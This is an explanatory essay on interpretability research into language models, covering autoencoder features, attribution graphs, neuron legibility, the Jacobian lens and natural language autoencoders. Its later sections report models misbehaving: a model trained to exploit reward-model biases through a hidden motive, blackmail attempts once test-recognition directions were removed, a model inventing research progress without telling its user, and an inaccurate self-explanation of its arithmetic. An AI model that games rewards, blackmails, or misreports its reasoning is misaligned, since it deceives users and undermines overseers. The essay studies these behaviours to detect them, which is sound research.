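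The linear probe showed that the activations contained information about harmful intent, which a small set of features didn't capture well. The features could still be real, since a real feature can be less useful than a probe trained for the purpose. But in experiments by Korznikov and colleagues, partly random autoencoders scored nearly as well as trained ones. Together, these results make it hard to regard an autoencoder's dictionary as the list of variables in Olah's compiled program.

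### From features to an attribution graph

A list of features also doesn't show how some of them produce others. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic developed attribution graphs to show this and described them in *Circuit Tracing* (March 2025). A companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model of the time.

The researchers first trained a substitute for the model's MLP layers. It uses features that are usually zero to predict an MLP layer's output from its input, whereas an autoencoder copies activations. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can add to the output of that MLP layer and every later one. The substitute for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features.

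In an 18-layer test model, the substitute led to the same most likely next token as the original for only about half of the prompts, so the researchers correct it separately for each prompt. They run the original model, record how much each attention head attends to each token, and hold these proportions fixed. They then add the difference between the original's output and the substitute's at each layer and position. The corrected version gives exactly the same final output as the original, but the corrections are unexplained and appear in the graph as "error nodes".

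With attention fixed, the direct effect of one feature on another is a simple product:

effect of s on t = activation of s × weight from s to t

The weight combines all the direct routes from s to t, including those through attention heads. The input to feature t is the sum of the effects of all earlier features, the input tokens and the errors, plus a constant. In the diagram, features are points and effects are arrows.

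The full graph is too large to read, so the researchers remove points and arrows that have little influence on the answer. This typically removes about 90% of the points and reduces the share of the behaviour explained by about 20%. People then name the remaining features and put similar ones into groups.

The original model may work differently from the substitute, so the last step is to test the graph by changing features in the original. For a prompt asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph had a group of "Texas" features leading to the answer "Austin". When the researchers replaced these with "California" features, the model answered "Sacramento".

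Attribution graphs also omit inactive parts, even when those parts matter for other inputs. In the exclusive-or network, for the input (1, 0), h₁ adds 1 to the output and h₂ is 0, so the graph contains only h₁. A network that only counts ones would have the same graph. The graph doesn't show that the exclusive-or network outputs 0 for two ones, because h₂, the part responsible, is inactive. Ameisen and colleagues list inactive features among the method's limitations. Another is attention, since the method treats where each head attends as given and doesn't explain it.

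Anthropic's researchers got satisfying insight from the graphs for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in those cases, they explained only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Reading the graph for a prompt of a few dozen words could take hours. The published examples come from the successful quarter, so they aren't a fair sample of the method's results.

### How a language model adds 36 and 59

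One of those examples is addition. When Claude 3.5 Haiku received the problem 36 + 59, the graph showed two paths working in parallel.

| Stage | Rough size | Last digit |
|---|---|---|
| Second number | Near 57 | Ends in 9 |
| Both numbers | Near 36 plus near 60 | Ends in 6 plus ends in 9 |
| Sum | Near 92 | Ends in 5 |

The answer comes from combining the two paths. Of the numbers that end in 5, 95 is 3 away from the estimate of 92, and the next closest, 85, is 7 away. The method works whenever the estimate is less than 5 away from the true sum. Rounding both numbers to the nearest ten would be too imprecise, because it would give 100, which is exactly halfway between 95 and 105.

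At school, people learn to add 6 and 9 by writing down the 5 and carrying the 1. Claude 3.5 Haiku described this method when the researchers asked how it had got its answer, but they found no sign of the method in the graph. The method gives the right sum for every pair of numbers, so the model's description would pass any test that checked only answers. Anthropic's explanation is that the model learned to add during training, and separately learned from people's writing how to explain addition.

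The "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" feature was also active in texts with no visible sum. In a list of references, for example, the model used it to predict the year a journal volume was published, which requires adding the volume number to a starting year. This is good evidence that the feature is a reusable part and that its name fits more than one prompt.

Studies of other models describe addition differently. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin et al., 2024) reported that models such as Llama 3 8B use a "bag of heuristics". Individual neurons respond to simple patterns, such as a result between 150 and 180, and their combined effect makes the right answer the most likely. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) argued that three models place numbers on a helix and add by rotation, as in the Clock method for modular addition. The helix combines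 a straight line with circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. On the circle that repeats every 10, 36 is at 0.6 of a turn and 59 is at 0.9. Adding these gives 1.5 turns, which ends at 0.5, the position of numbers ending in 5, such as the answer, 95.

All these accounts combine information about size with information about remainders. They differ on how the model gets the last digit, so damaging the model should have different effects under each. If the model looks up each pair of digits separately, removing the entry for 6 and 9 should disrupt 36 + 59 but not 34 + 52. If it rotates a circle, damaging the circle should cause errors in last digits generally.

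The models may really differ, as the networks that learned to sort did. But the methods also affect what researchers find. A substitute trained to use few features at a time will tend to resemble a lookup table, while a researcher who fits waves to the activations will tend to find waves. Both descriptions might fit the same units. In modular addition, for example, a unit that adds two waves and applies ReLU responds only to certain sums, so a researcher could easily mistake it for an entry in a table.

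### Training models to be legible

OpenAI tried training a model that would be easier to understand. In an ordinary network, each neuron connects to thousands of others. The researchers forced most of the weights to be zero, so each neuron had only a few dozen connections.

One of their small models had learned to close quotation marks in Python, where a string must end with the same kind of mark, single or double, that it starts with. In the first MLP layer, one neuron detects an opening mark of either kind, and another distinguishes single from double. Later, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string, where the model predicts the matching mark. This small circuit still did the task when the researchers removed the rest of the model, and the model failed when they deleted the circuit's few connections.

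This explanation is about as clear as the one for the exclusive-or network, and the model was trained on real text. But OpenAI estimated that sparse models like this one need roughly 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as ordinary models of the same ability, which makes them impractical for leading chatbots. Understanding a sparse model also doesn't tell us how an ordinary one does the same task.

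### Splitting the weights instead

Autoencoders split up a model's activations, whereas parameter decomposition, which Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues introduced in 2025, splits up its weights. The method looks for simple components that add up to the original weights, with only a few needed for any one input. Switching off the others should leave the output for that input almost unchanged.

The first layer of the counting network has four weights, all equal to 1, and one component accounts for all of them. It adds the two inputs and sends the sum to both hidden units. The first layer of the other exclusive-or network also needs only one component, which subtracts x₂ from x₁ and sends the difference to one hidden unit and its negative to the other. The decomposition therefore distinguishes two networks that give the same answers for all four possible inputs. It also groups weights that belong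 to different neurons, which someone studying one neuron at a time might miss.

In a language model, one such method found fewer working components in the MLP layers than there were neurons. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, uses this as evidence that the neurons don't hold extra features. She still expects superposition in the residual stream, where the need for it is much greater. GPT-3, for example, has about 4.7 million MLP neurons, which all write into a stream of only 12,288 numbers. She argues that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. If Linsefors is right, researchers were right to look for overlapping features in the residual stream, but they didn't need to give up on neurons.

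### Were the neurons legible all along?

Cammarata helped make the original case for superposition but now thinks it rested on misread evidence. According to *Media Monitor*, the neuron for cats and cars was responding to a V shape that both have. In the original example of superposition, a car feature seemed to be spread over a set of dog neurons so that later neurons could recover it. Cammarata now says no later neuron reads that combination.

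He also retrained the image model with later improvements to the architecture, keeping its size and training data the same. Almost none of the neurons in the original model's last layer were easy to interpret, compared with 99–100% in the new version.

For language models, Cammarata's figures come from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. A neuron's activation in this model is the product of two numbers, so it can be strongly positive or strongly negative. Cammarata calls these two sides the neuron's poles and counts them separately. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of the poles have one main function, about 7% have two related functions, and 2–4% are not yet understood. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. The two figures come from different models, tools and criteria,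 so they don't show how much legibility itself has improved.

The percentages also depend on what counts as one job. One neuron first learned to detect "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata calls this recursive generalization and counts the results as related uses, but a stricter rater might count several jobs. Another neuron responds strongly to the Titanic and weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, so its count depends on how weak an activation the rater includes. In many of its seemingly unrelated uses, this neuron was detecting that the next word would be "boat", which the tool had missed because it used only the preceding text.

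Cammarata doesn't think much depends on the exact score. But the 90% figure is hard to test, because a determined rater can find a connection between most pairs of things. The claim about growth is easier to test, since researchers can check saved versions of a model to see whether new uses develop from old ones.

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) relied less on such judgements in the technical paper that followed in November, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They studied another Qwen model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture of experts. Its MLP layers consist of many separate blocks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them.

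First they set the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the chosen experts to zero, which raised the loss by 2.9%. They then traced which earlier neurons caused each strong activation and which later neurons it affected, and grouped similar cases together. Most neurons had only one group, or one that mattered far more than the rest.

AI agents ran experiments on neurons and wrote descriptions of them. Given a description, another model could tell text that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy, because a description of a Colorado neuron only has to mention Colorado to pass. A harder test switched a neuron off and replaced its strong activations with ones predicted from the description. The replacements repaired 73% of the repairable damage caused by switching the neuron off. The agents could also write texts that activated neurons more strongly than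 anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens, which shows that the descriptions worked beyond the examples they came from.

### How many neurons does one word need?

The 92.2% has drawn detailed criticism. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, points out that Tigges and colleagues left one expert untouched, the one that processes every token. Including it, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons, not 7.8%. (With a better way of choosing which neurons to keep, 12% would have been enough.)

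inneratom-ai then measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each token if the loss may rise by no more than 2.9%. Larger models needed a smaller share but a larger number.

| Family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
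| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

In Gemma 3, the share of neurons needed for one token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the total number of neurons grew 36-fold. Reading descriptions of the 286,000 neurons needed for one token in the largest model would take 33 days without a break, at ten seconds per description.

Explaining a single answer may take far fewer parts. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons are as sparse a set of features as those from sparse autoencoders, and they built a method for tracing circuits directly through neurons. The method doesn't require training a substitute, so researchers don't have to wonder whether the substitute works like the original.

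testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, asks which texts Goodfire's results depend on. People want explanations partly to predict what models will do in unusual situations, so the essay suggests testing the descriptions on gibberish, on patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt, and on attempts to get round its safety training. A description that works on ordinary web pages could fail on all of these, just as some of the sorting networks failed on consecutive numbers.

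*Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, and that Neel Nanda called the work interesting but not a significant update to the big picture. Both comments came before the November paper, which addresses Potts's criticism better than Nanda's.

### Looking at what neurons write

Part of the disagreement over neurons comes from describing them by their inputs. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to the residual stream. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds "John" in two seemingly unrelated cases, when it activates for the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for the fourth Gospel's author. An automated description of this neuron based on its inputs doesn't mention the name.

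In the sampled cases, neurons added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. Facts were usually spread over many neurons, so making a model get a fact wrong required changing many neurons. But most of the neurons involved represented something related to the fact.

These descriptions are already useful. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap picked out neurons that generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Most of the methods they tested for making a model "unlearn" dangerous knowledge seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it.

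### Does a language model have anything like an adder?

Engineers can rely on a CPU's full adder because it always does the same job and has a fixed interface. Some parts of a language model also seem to keep the same job. For example, the "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" feature did the same job in arithmetic problems and in lists of references. Neurons have the further advantage of being part of the model itself, so two researchers studying the same model will find the same neurons, but their autoencoders may give them different features.

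The interfaces between a language model's parts are much weaker. Every later layer can read what a neuron writes into the residual stream, so the neuron's effects have no fixed boundary. Shone and Dunlap moved neurons' outputs from one layer to another and found that they keep roughly the same meaning across most layers. This shared code is a little like the agreed voltages on a chip, which let any gate read any other gate's signal, but it doesn't limit which parts of the model affect each other.

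Researchers can sometimes understand one level without understanding the level below. For example, the two-path explanation of 36 + 59 makes sense without a list of the neurons involved. But an engineer can use the adder's table to prove what eight adders in a row will do with any pair of numbers. Nobody can use a language model's addition features to prove what it will do, because other parts of the model might interfere. Most work on neurons also leaves out the attention heads, which control what information reaches each position.

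Naming a part is also easier than knowing how it computes. For the feature that responds to 6 and 9, both are within reach. If one earlier feature is 1 when the first number ends in 6, and another is 1 when the second ends in 9, then

ReLU(first ends in 6 + second ends in 9 − 1)

is 1 only when both are true. This is the same arithmetic as h₂ in the exclusive-or network. A real feature would have less tidy weights, but the graph shows which earlier features activate it and by how much.

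For most neurons in a large model, researchers have at best a name. Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million MLP neurons, so even the 2–4% of poles that Cammarata doesn't yet understand number between 65,000 and 130,000. Even a correct name can leave most of the computation unexplained. "Adds John" accurately describes the neuron in Llama and correctly predicts its contribution to the output. But explaining how the model gets from a question about a password cracker to that name still requires tracing the neurons and attention heads that activate the neuron.

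## What do we learn by translating a language model's activations into words?

Tracing an answer through neurons and attention heads is slow, even when every neuron is labeled. Some newer tools instead translate a model's whole state at one position in the text into words. These translations can reveal properties that researchers didn't think to look for, whereas an ordinary probe only tests for a property chosen beforehand.

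In 2026, Anthropic's researchers published two methods for translating a language model's activations into words. The Jacobian lens gives a ranked list of single words, and a natural language autoencoder writes a few short paragraphs.

### The Jacobian lens

Researchers have long used the logit lens, which applies a language model's last step, the unembedding, to earlier layers to show which word the model would output if it stopped there. It often gives meaningless fragments in early layers, because the residual stream there doesn't yet represent information in a form the unembedding can decode.

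In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) corrected for this by measuring how a small change to the stream at one layer affects the stream at the end. A table of these effects is called a Jacobian. If the stream has 1,000 numbers, the table has a million entries, one for each pair of an earlier number and a final one.

The effects depend on the text, so the researchers averaged them over 1,000 passages of 128 tokens. For each position t, they included the effects on that position and on every later position t′:

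J = average of (∂ final stream at t′ / ∂ stream at this layer at t), for t′ ≥ t

This gives one table J for each layer. To read an activation h, they multiply it by J and then apply the model's usual last steps, a normalisation and the unembedding U:

word scores = softmax(U × norm(J × h))

The readout lists the highest-scoring words, which the activation would tend to make the model say, now or later, averaged over many texts. The model may never say them in this particular text.

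Averaging can also hide an input's effect. Suppose the inputs to the counting network for exclusive-or can be any numbers between 0 and 1. Raising x₁ slightly raises the output if the inputs add up to less than 1, and lowers it by the same amount if they add up to more. If the inputs are evenly spread, the two effects average to zero. A Jacobian lens on the input layer would therefore show nothing, although the output depends on x₁ everywhere. On the hidden layer, the effects of h₁ and h₂ on the output are always 1 and −2, so the lens would give the output exactly.

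The lens's readouts are mostly noise for roughly the first third of a language model's layers. Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether the lens fails to read those layers or they contain nothing that the model could put into words. The lens is also limited to single tokens, so "blackmail" shows up as "black".

In October, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) described an improved version, the J++ lens, in *Circuits Updates*. Some positions have very noisy effects that spoil the average. The new version sorts the activations at each layer into clusters, computes a Jacobian for each cluster and combines the Jacobians using learned weights, which mostly discard the bad clusters. It also calculates the effects differently, following *R-Lens*, a forum post that reported clearer readouts in early layers. The result is still one table per layer, so the new lens is as easy to apply as the old one. It also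 showed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably.

### Swapping a spider for an ant

Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The readout in the middle layers included "spider", which is in neither the prompt nor the answer. They then swapped the amounts of the "spider" and "ant" directions in each activation and left the rest unchanged. The model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

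On 50 prompts of this kind, swapping the unspoken middle step produced the matching answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping the answers directly worked only in later layers, so the model seems to have used the animal before it worked out the number. This is evidence against the possibility that the "spider" direction simply contained some "8".

In another experiment, Sonnet 4.5 read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" while it read the question.

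| Task | Answer before the swap | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in that language | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Name the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | In Spanish | In Spanish |
| Say whether a French sentence interrupts the passage | Yes | Yes |

The word "Spanish" appeared in the readouts about equally often in all these tasks, but it affected only the first three answers. A word in the readout can therefore be irrelevant to the output, as h₃ is in the exclusive-or network.

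The opposite also happens. When Sonnet 4.5 continued a text with lines of a fixed width, it broke its own lines in about the right place, but no numbers appeared in the readouts. Swapping numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties made no difference. When researchers asked it how long a line was, numbers did appear, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. So the model keeps track of line width in some way that the lens doesn't detect.

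At any one position, about 25 words are active in this way, and together they account for less than 10% of the variation in the activations. Removing the ten strongest at every position barely affected performance on multiple-choice questions or judgements of whether a text was positive. Removing them in the middle layers reduced accuracy on questions like the one about the spider to almost zero.

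Gurnee and colleagues compare these words to a "global workspace", which in one theory of the brain makes a small amount of information available to many processes at once. They take no position on whether the models have experiences. Anthropic also published commentaries by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, including one in which Neel Nanda replicated some of the findings on an open-weight model. *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic requested, concludes that the lens is clearly finding something significant, whether or not the analogy holds, but warns against reading too much into explanations made after the fact. The forum post *J-Lens* reports a failed attempt to replicate the lens's results on GPT-2, a much older and smaller model.

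### Turning an activation into a paragraph

A natural language autoencoder consists of two copies of the language model under study. The verbalizer receives an activation in place of one token in its prompt and writes a description of it. The reconstructor reads only this description and tries to produce the original activation. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained both to minimise the squared error:

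loss = average of ‖h − R(V(h))‖²

Here h is the activation, V(h) the verbalizer's description and R(V(h)) the reconstruction. The reconstructor learns by ordinary gradient descent. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for descriptions that lead to a smaller error. The researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − loss / (average squared distance of the activations from their mean)

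A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and always guessing the average activation scores 0.

The loss doesn't require readable text, and in some early runs the descriptions became garbled while the score went up. The researchers avoided this by first training both copies on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, and by penalising the verbalizer for moving too far from its starting point. The first stage gave a score of 0.3 to 0.4, and reinforcement learning raised it to 0.6 to 0.8. But Opus 4.5 wrote the summaries by reading passages of text and guessing what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each. The verbalizer therefore starts out imitating one model's guesses about another, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases.

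They tested autoencoders for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 on five tasks where they could tell what information the activations should contain. All three improved during training, though sometimes only slightly. On a classification task, for example, the Opus 4.6 autoencoder went from 83% to 86%. That autoencoder had the lowest reconstruction score of the three but did best on four of the five tasks. The results show that the descriptions became more informative. They don't show that these tasks require an autoencoder, since a language model that read the original text would probably do well on all five.

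A harder test used a version of Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to have a hidden motive. The model exploited supposed biases in the systems that score a model's answers during training, for example by adding chocolate to recipes. An AI agent had to find the motive behind this odd behaviour. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that agents with an autoencoder succeeded 12–15% of the time without access to the training data. Agents without one succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools.

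That is a large improvement, but the agents still failed at least 85% of the time. The autoencoder mainly helped them connect an odd behaviour they had already noticed to its cause, and didn't help them find many more of these behaviours. When agents had access to the documents that had taught the model about the biases, searching them worked well without an autoencoder.

### Why a false description can score well

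The descriptions often contain false statements. When Opus 4.6 was writing a rhyme about a rabbit, the verbalizer's description quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which wasn't in the text. For a passage about Korean historical records, the description named a chronicle that the passage never mentions.

In the exclusive-or network, for example, the hidden units have the same activations for the inputs (0, 1) and (1, 0). Suppose one verbalizer describes the hidden activations specifically and another describes them vaguely.

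| Inputs | h₁, h₂ | Specific description | Vague description |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0 | Neither input is 1 | Neither input is 1 |
| 0, 1 | 1, 0 | Only the first input is 1 (false) | At least one input is 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1, 0 | Only the first input is 1 | At least one input is 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2, 1 | Both inputs are 1 | At least one input is 1 |

One of the specific descriptions is false, but they score 1 because a reconstructor can recover every activation from them. The vague descriptions are all true but score only 0.52, because the reconstructor can do no better with "at least one input is 1" than guess the average of three activations. "Exactly one input is 1" would be both true and precise, but it wouldn't lower the verbalizer's loss compared with "only the first input is 1".

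Šekrst and Geld (2026) make this objection in general terms in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*. They argue that a good reconstruction shows that a description is enough to identify an activation, but not that the description is correct. Anthropic's results support them, since the rate of false claims stayed roughly the same during training even as the reconstructions improved.

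*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) therefore judges each claim in a description separately, by whether it is true of the activation and based on it. These two tests don't establish whether the model uses the information, as the swap from Spanish to French showed.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the verbalizer's descriptions carried information in a hidden code. Paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points or translating them into French reduced the reconstruction score only a little, which suggests that the ordinary meaning of the words carries most of the information. But a description that only states the input, such as "only the first input is 1", could pass the same tests, so they don't show that the descriptions explain how the model computes.

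The researchers found some ways to tell which of a translation's claims to trust. Claims about the general topic were true more often than claims about names or quotations, and claims that recurred at several nearby positions were true more often than claims that appeared once. Deleting a true claim usually harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to show whether any single claim was true. These findings all concern claims about the text, which anyone can check by reading it. It is harder to know whether they also hold for claims about the model's reasoning.

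Changing a description and observing the effect gives better evidence. For the rabbit rhyme, the researchers rewrote the description to be about a mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the outputs to the model's activations. The model changed its rhyme as intended about half the time. That success rate is modest, but editing an invented detail would be unlikely to change the rhyme at all.

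Other researchers have tried the method on models trained to conceal a particular word. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues gave the verbalizer the difference between each model's activations and those of the original model, and recovered the word in most cases. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Bazzani and Mossing developed extensions that let an autoencoder use activations from several layers and positions, and that reduce the number of false claims. They also found that longer training could make the descriptions worse for some kinds of auditing.

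### Asking an activation a question

An activation oracle is a copy of a language model, trained to answer questions about activations, such as which language a text is in. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes oracles for four models, each trained on about a million examples. Training an oracle for a model with 8 billion parameters takes about ten hours on a single high-end chip, which is much less computation than training an autoencoder takes.

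Someone who knows what they want to find out can ask an oracle directly, but the question can suggest an answer. An oracle asked whether a model represents the user as Russian might say yes because that seems plausible. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that rewording a question could change their oracles' scores by 10%. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, a paper from November 2026, controls for the effect of word order by asking whether a model is in "evaluation or deployment" and then asking again with the two words reversed.

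An oracle can also give a correct answer for the wrong reason. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that an oracle may reconstruct the surrounding text from an activation and answer from that text. If someone asks whether a model has noticed a bug, the oracle might find the bug in the reconstructed text rather than detect whether the model noticed it. A verbalizer could do the same, since it is also a capable language model.

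### Did the model treat it as a test?

Developers test how a model behaves when, for example, it has an opportunity to blackmail someone. The results are less informative if the model behaves well only because it recognises the test. Sometimes a model writes that it suspects a test, but it could also represent the situation as a test without saying so.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for signs that Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested. For each transcript, they translated the activations at 50 random tokens of the model's responses and had another model check whether any of the descriptions referred to a test. They flagged 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a popular programming benchmark. They also flagged 16% of transcripts from a test of destructive behaviour while coding, although the model never wrote in that test that it suspected anything. They flagged less than 1%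 of real conversations.

The exact percentages don't mean much, because one of a transcript's 50 descriptions is enough to flag it. If one description in 200 mentioned a test by mistake, about 22% of transcripts would be flagged. The low rate in real conversations suggests that mistakes are rarer than that, though they could be more common for text that looks like an exam.

Nobody can check directly whether the model represented a situation as a test, so the researchers changed the prompts and activations in ways that should affect it. They rewrote test prompts to sound like real requests, for example by turning a chemistry exam question into a message from someone who had just run the experiment. The number of flagged transcripts fell or stayed the same in all 11 sets of prompts. But the rewriting also removed the exam format, so a verbalizer that only described the format would give the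 same result. The researchers also added to the activations a direction that distinguishes prompts about testing from similar prompts, and the number of flagged transcripts rose or fell as expected. This shows that the verbalizer responds to that direction, but not that the model was using it before the researchers added it.

Agreement between different methods is stronger evidence. Gurnee and colleagues scored activations from Opus 4.6 by how strongly the Jacobian lens showed "fictional" and "simulation". About 85% of the time, a position that the autoencoder had flagged scored higher than one it hadn't. The lens doesn't use a second language model that could invent an answer, so this agreement is hard to explain if the verbalizer was making things up.

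The methods also miss things. In the blackmail test, the autoencoder flagged fewer transcripts than the researchers could find by reading what the model wrote. The descriptions didn't mention a suspicion even right next to the text where the model wrote one.

Gurnee and colleagues tested whether recognising the blackmail scenario as a test affected what Sonnet 4.5 did. They removed the directions for 28 words and word fragments, such as "fake", "fictional" and "scenario", from its activations.

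| Result | Normal model | With the directions removed |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote that it was in a test | 71% | 3% |
| Attempted blackmail | 0 of 180 runs | 13 of 180 runs |

The model still refused in 93% of runs, usually on the grounds that blackmail is wrong. Recognising the test appears to have been one reason for its good behaviour, but it wasn't the only one. Removing "fake" could also affect how the model judges anything else that might be fake, so the 13 attempts may not have happened only because the model no longer recognised a test.

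The lens also helped to explain a misleading answer. An AI auditor gave Opus 4.5 invented search results saying that Anthropic had closed its interpretability team. The model ignored them and described made-up research progress. While it was processing the results, the readouts included "fake", "injection" and "fraud". The model had apparently classified the results as a prompt injection (planted text meant to manipulate a model) and didn't tell the user.

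### Reading registers without the manual

A debugger is a similar tool for CPUs. It pauses a program and displays the contents of the processor's registers, and it can also change them. Suppose we use one on the 6502 program that adds 92 and 45. The accumulator contains 92, and after the next instruction it contains 137. A programmer who knows the instruction set can tell that this instruction adds and that the result is right.

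Someone who doesn't know the instruction set could guess that the instruction adds 45. They could then change the 92 to 100 and get 145, which supports the guess. If they tried 220, they would get 9, because a byte can't hold 265. They would learn what the instruction does, but not how eight full adders and their carries do it.

The Jacobian lens gives a similar view of a language model's arithmetic. While Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the numbers 21, then 42, then 49 reached the top of the readout in successive layers. Sonnet 4.5 also had "doubled" in its readout, and swapping this for "tripled" changed its answer to 70, which is 21 × 3 + 7. So we know some of the values the model computes, their order and what happens if we change them. But the lens doesn't show how the model added 4 and 17. Swapping either number had almost no effect, and the 21 appeared already complete. Fraser-Taliente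 and colleagues likewise write that their autoencoders can't currently show which algorithms a model uses.

A debugger also copies each register exactly, whereas the words in the Jacobian lens account for less than a tenth of the variation in a model's activations. An autoencoder's descriptions account for more of it but include things that aren't there. A programmer puzzled by a register can look up the instruction in the CPU's manual, but nobody has such a manual for a language model.

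People fix many bugs with a debugger without thinking about the CPU's adders. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to messages in English. One such message mentioned vodka, but the autoencoder's descriptions referred to Russian before that word appeared, and the model still replied in Russian when researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". The researchers suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a reply left in the original language. They found such examples in the training data without working out how the model chooses a language.

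## Is a complete account of a language model possible, and do we need one?

Researchers traced Claude's unwanted Russian replies to faulty training examples without learning how the model chooses a language. A complete account would have to cover that choice and everything else the model does. Many researchers doubt that anyone will produce one soon. Gyges goes further and argues that some systems may have no account shorter than the system itself.

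### Could the shortest explanation be the model itself?

The argument starts from the training text, which records a vast number of unrelated facts, habits and exceptions. A network that predicts this text well must have absorbed many of them. If training has also made the network as efficient as possible, an accurate description can't leave anything out, and "the map and the territory are the same size", as Gyges writes. Nobody can hold billions of numbers in mind, so the network would be impossible to understand. Gyges predicts this for increasingly advanced systems, but doesn't present it as proven for current ones.

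The premise that nothing is wasted is false for present models, but the argument still holds if the waste is small enough. Some parts of a model duplicate others, which is why it can compensate when researchers delete one. The hidden units in a layer can also be reordered, along with their weights, without changing any output. One MLP layer of GPT-3 has 49,152 hidden units, and specifying their order takes about 700,000 bits. But the layer's weights take up about 19 billion bits at 16 bits each, so leaving out the order saves less than 0.004%, which wouldn't make GPT-3 easier to understand.

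It is weaker where it infers an irregular method from irregular data. A program that puts English verbs into the past tense needs a list of roughly 200 irregular verbs, because no rule produces "went" from "go". Yet one sentence explains how it works: it looks the verb up in the list and adds "-ed" if the verb isn't there. From this we can predict that the program would have turned "fax" into "faxed" even when the verb was new, and that deleting the entry for "go" will make it write "goed". The explanation describes the whole method, though it leaves out most of the program's content. A language model has no separate list, as the comparison with databases showed, so we can't assume that its content and method can be separated as easily.

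A short description can also fail to explain what a network does. DeepMind trained AlphaZero, a chess program built around a neural network, by giving it only the rules and having it play against itself. In principle, the rules, the training program and the starting random numbers determine every weight. Together they are far shorter than the list of weights, but they don't explain why AlphaZero sacrifices a knight.

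No one could prove that a particular language model has no short description, either. In the 1970s the mathematician Gregory Chaitin showed that any fixed set of axioms has a limit, and no proof from those axioms can show that a particular piece of data needs a program longer than that limit. For the usual axioms of mathematics, the limit is tiny compared with the size of a language model. The argument that a model can't be compressed therefore has to rest on people's failure to find a shorter description, and they may have lacked the right concepts. The weights of the network that adds mod 113 seemed to have no structure until someone thought to describe them using waves. CarolusRenniusVitellius (2026), in *Slouching Towards Interpretability*, argues that researchers still have no clear idea what a network's units of computation are. If so, they can't yet say how long a description in those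 units would be.

Researchers have looked for a complete account, and their failures follow a pattern. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published by Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team in December 2025, suggests that networks have some legible structure that drives their behaviour, plus a long tail of messy rules of thumb that also matter for performance. Larger sparse autoencoders find concepts that smaller ones missed, so the smaller ones' reconstruction error isn't only noise. An autoencoder can also score fairly well while missing a lot of structure. Bushnaq points out that one might capture only 10% of a model's features and still raise the loss by just a small fraction of a unit.

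Suppose a model used a million separate rules, with the second needed half as often as the first, the third a third as often, and so on. Word frequencies in English roughly follow this pattern. The thousand most common rules would cover 52% of cases, but covering 90% would take about 237,000. Someone who had described the first thousand could truthfully report great progress while being hardly any closer to a complete account.

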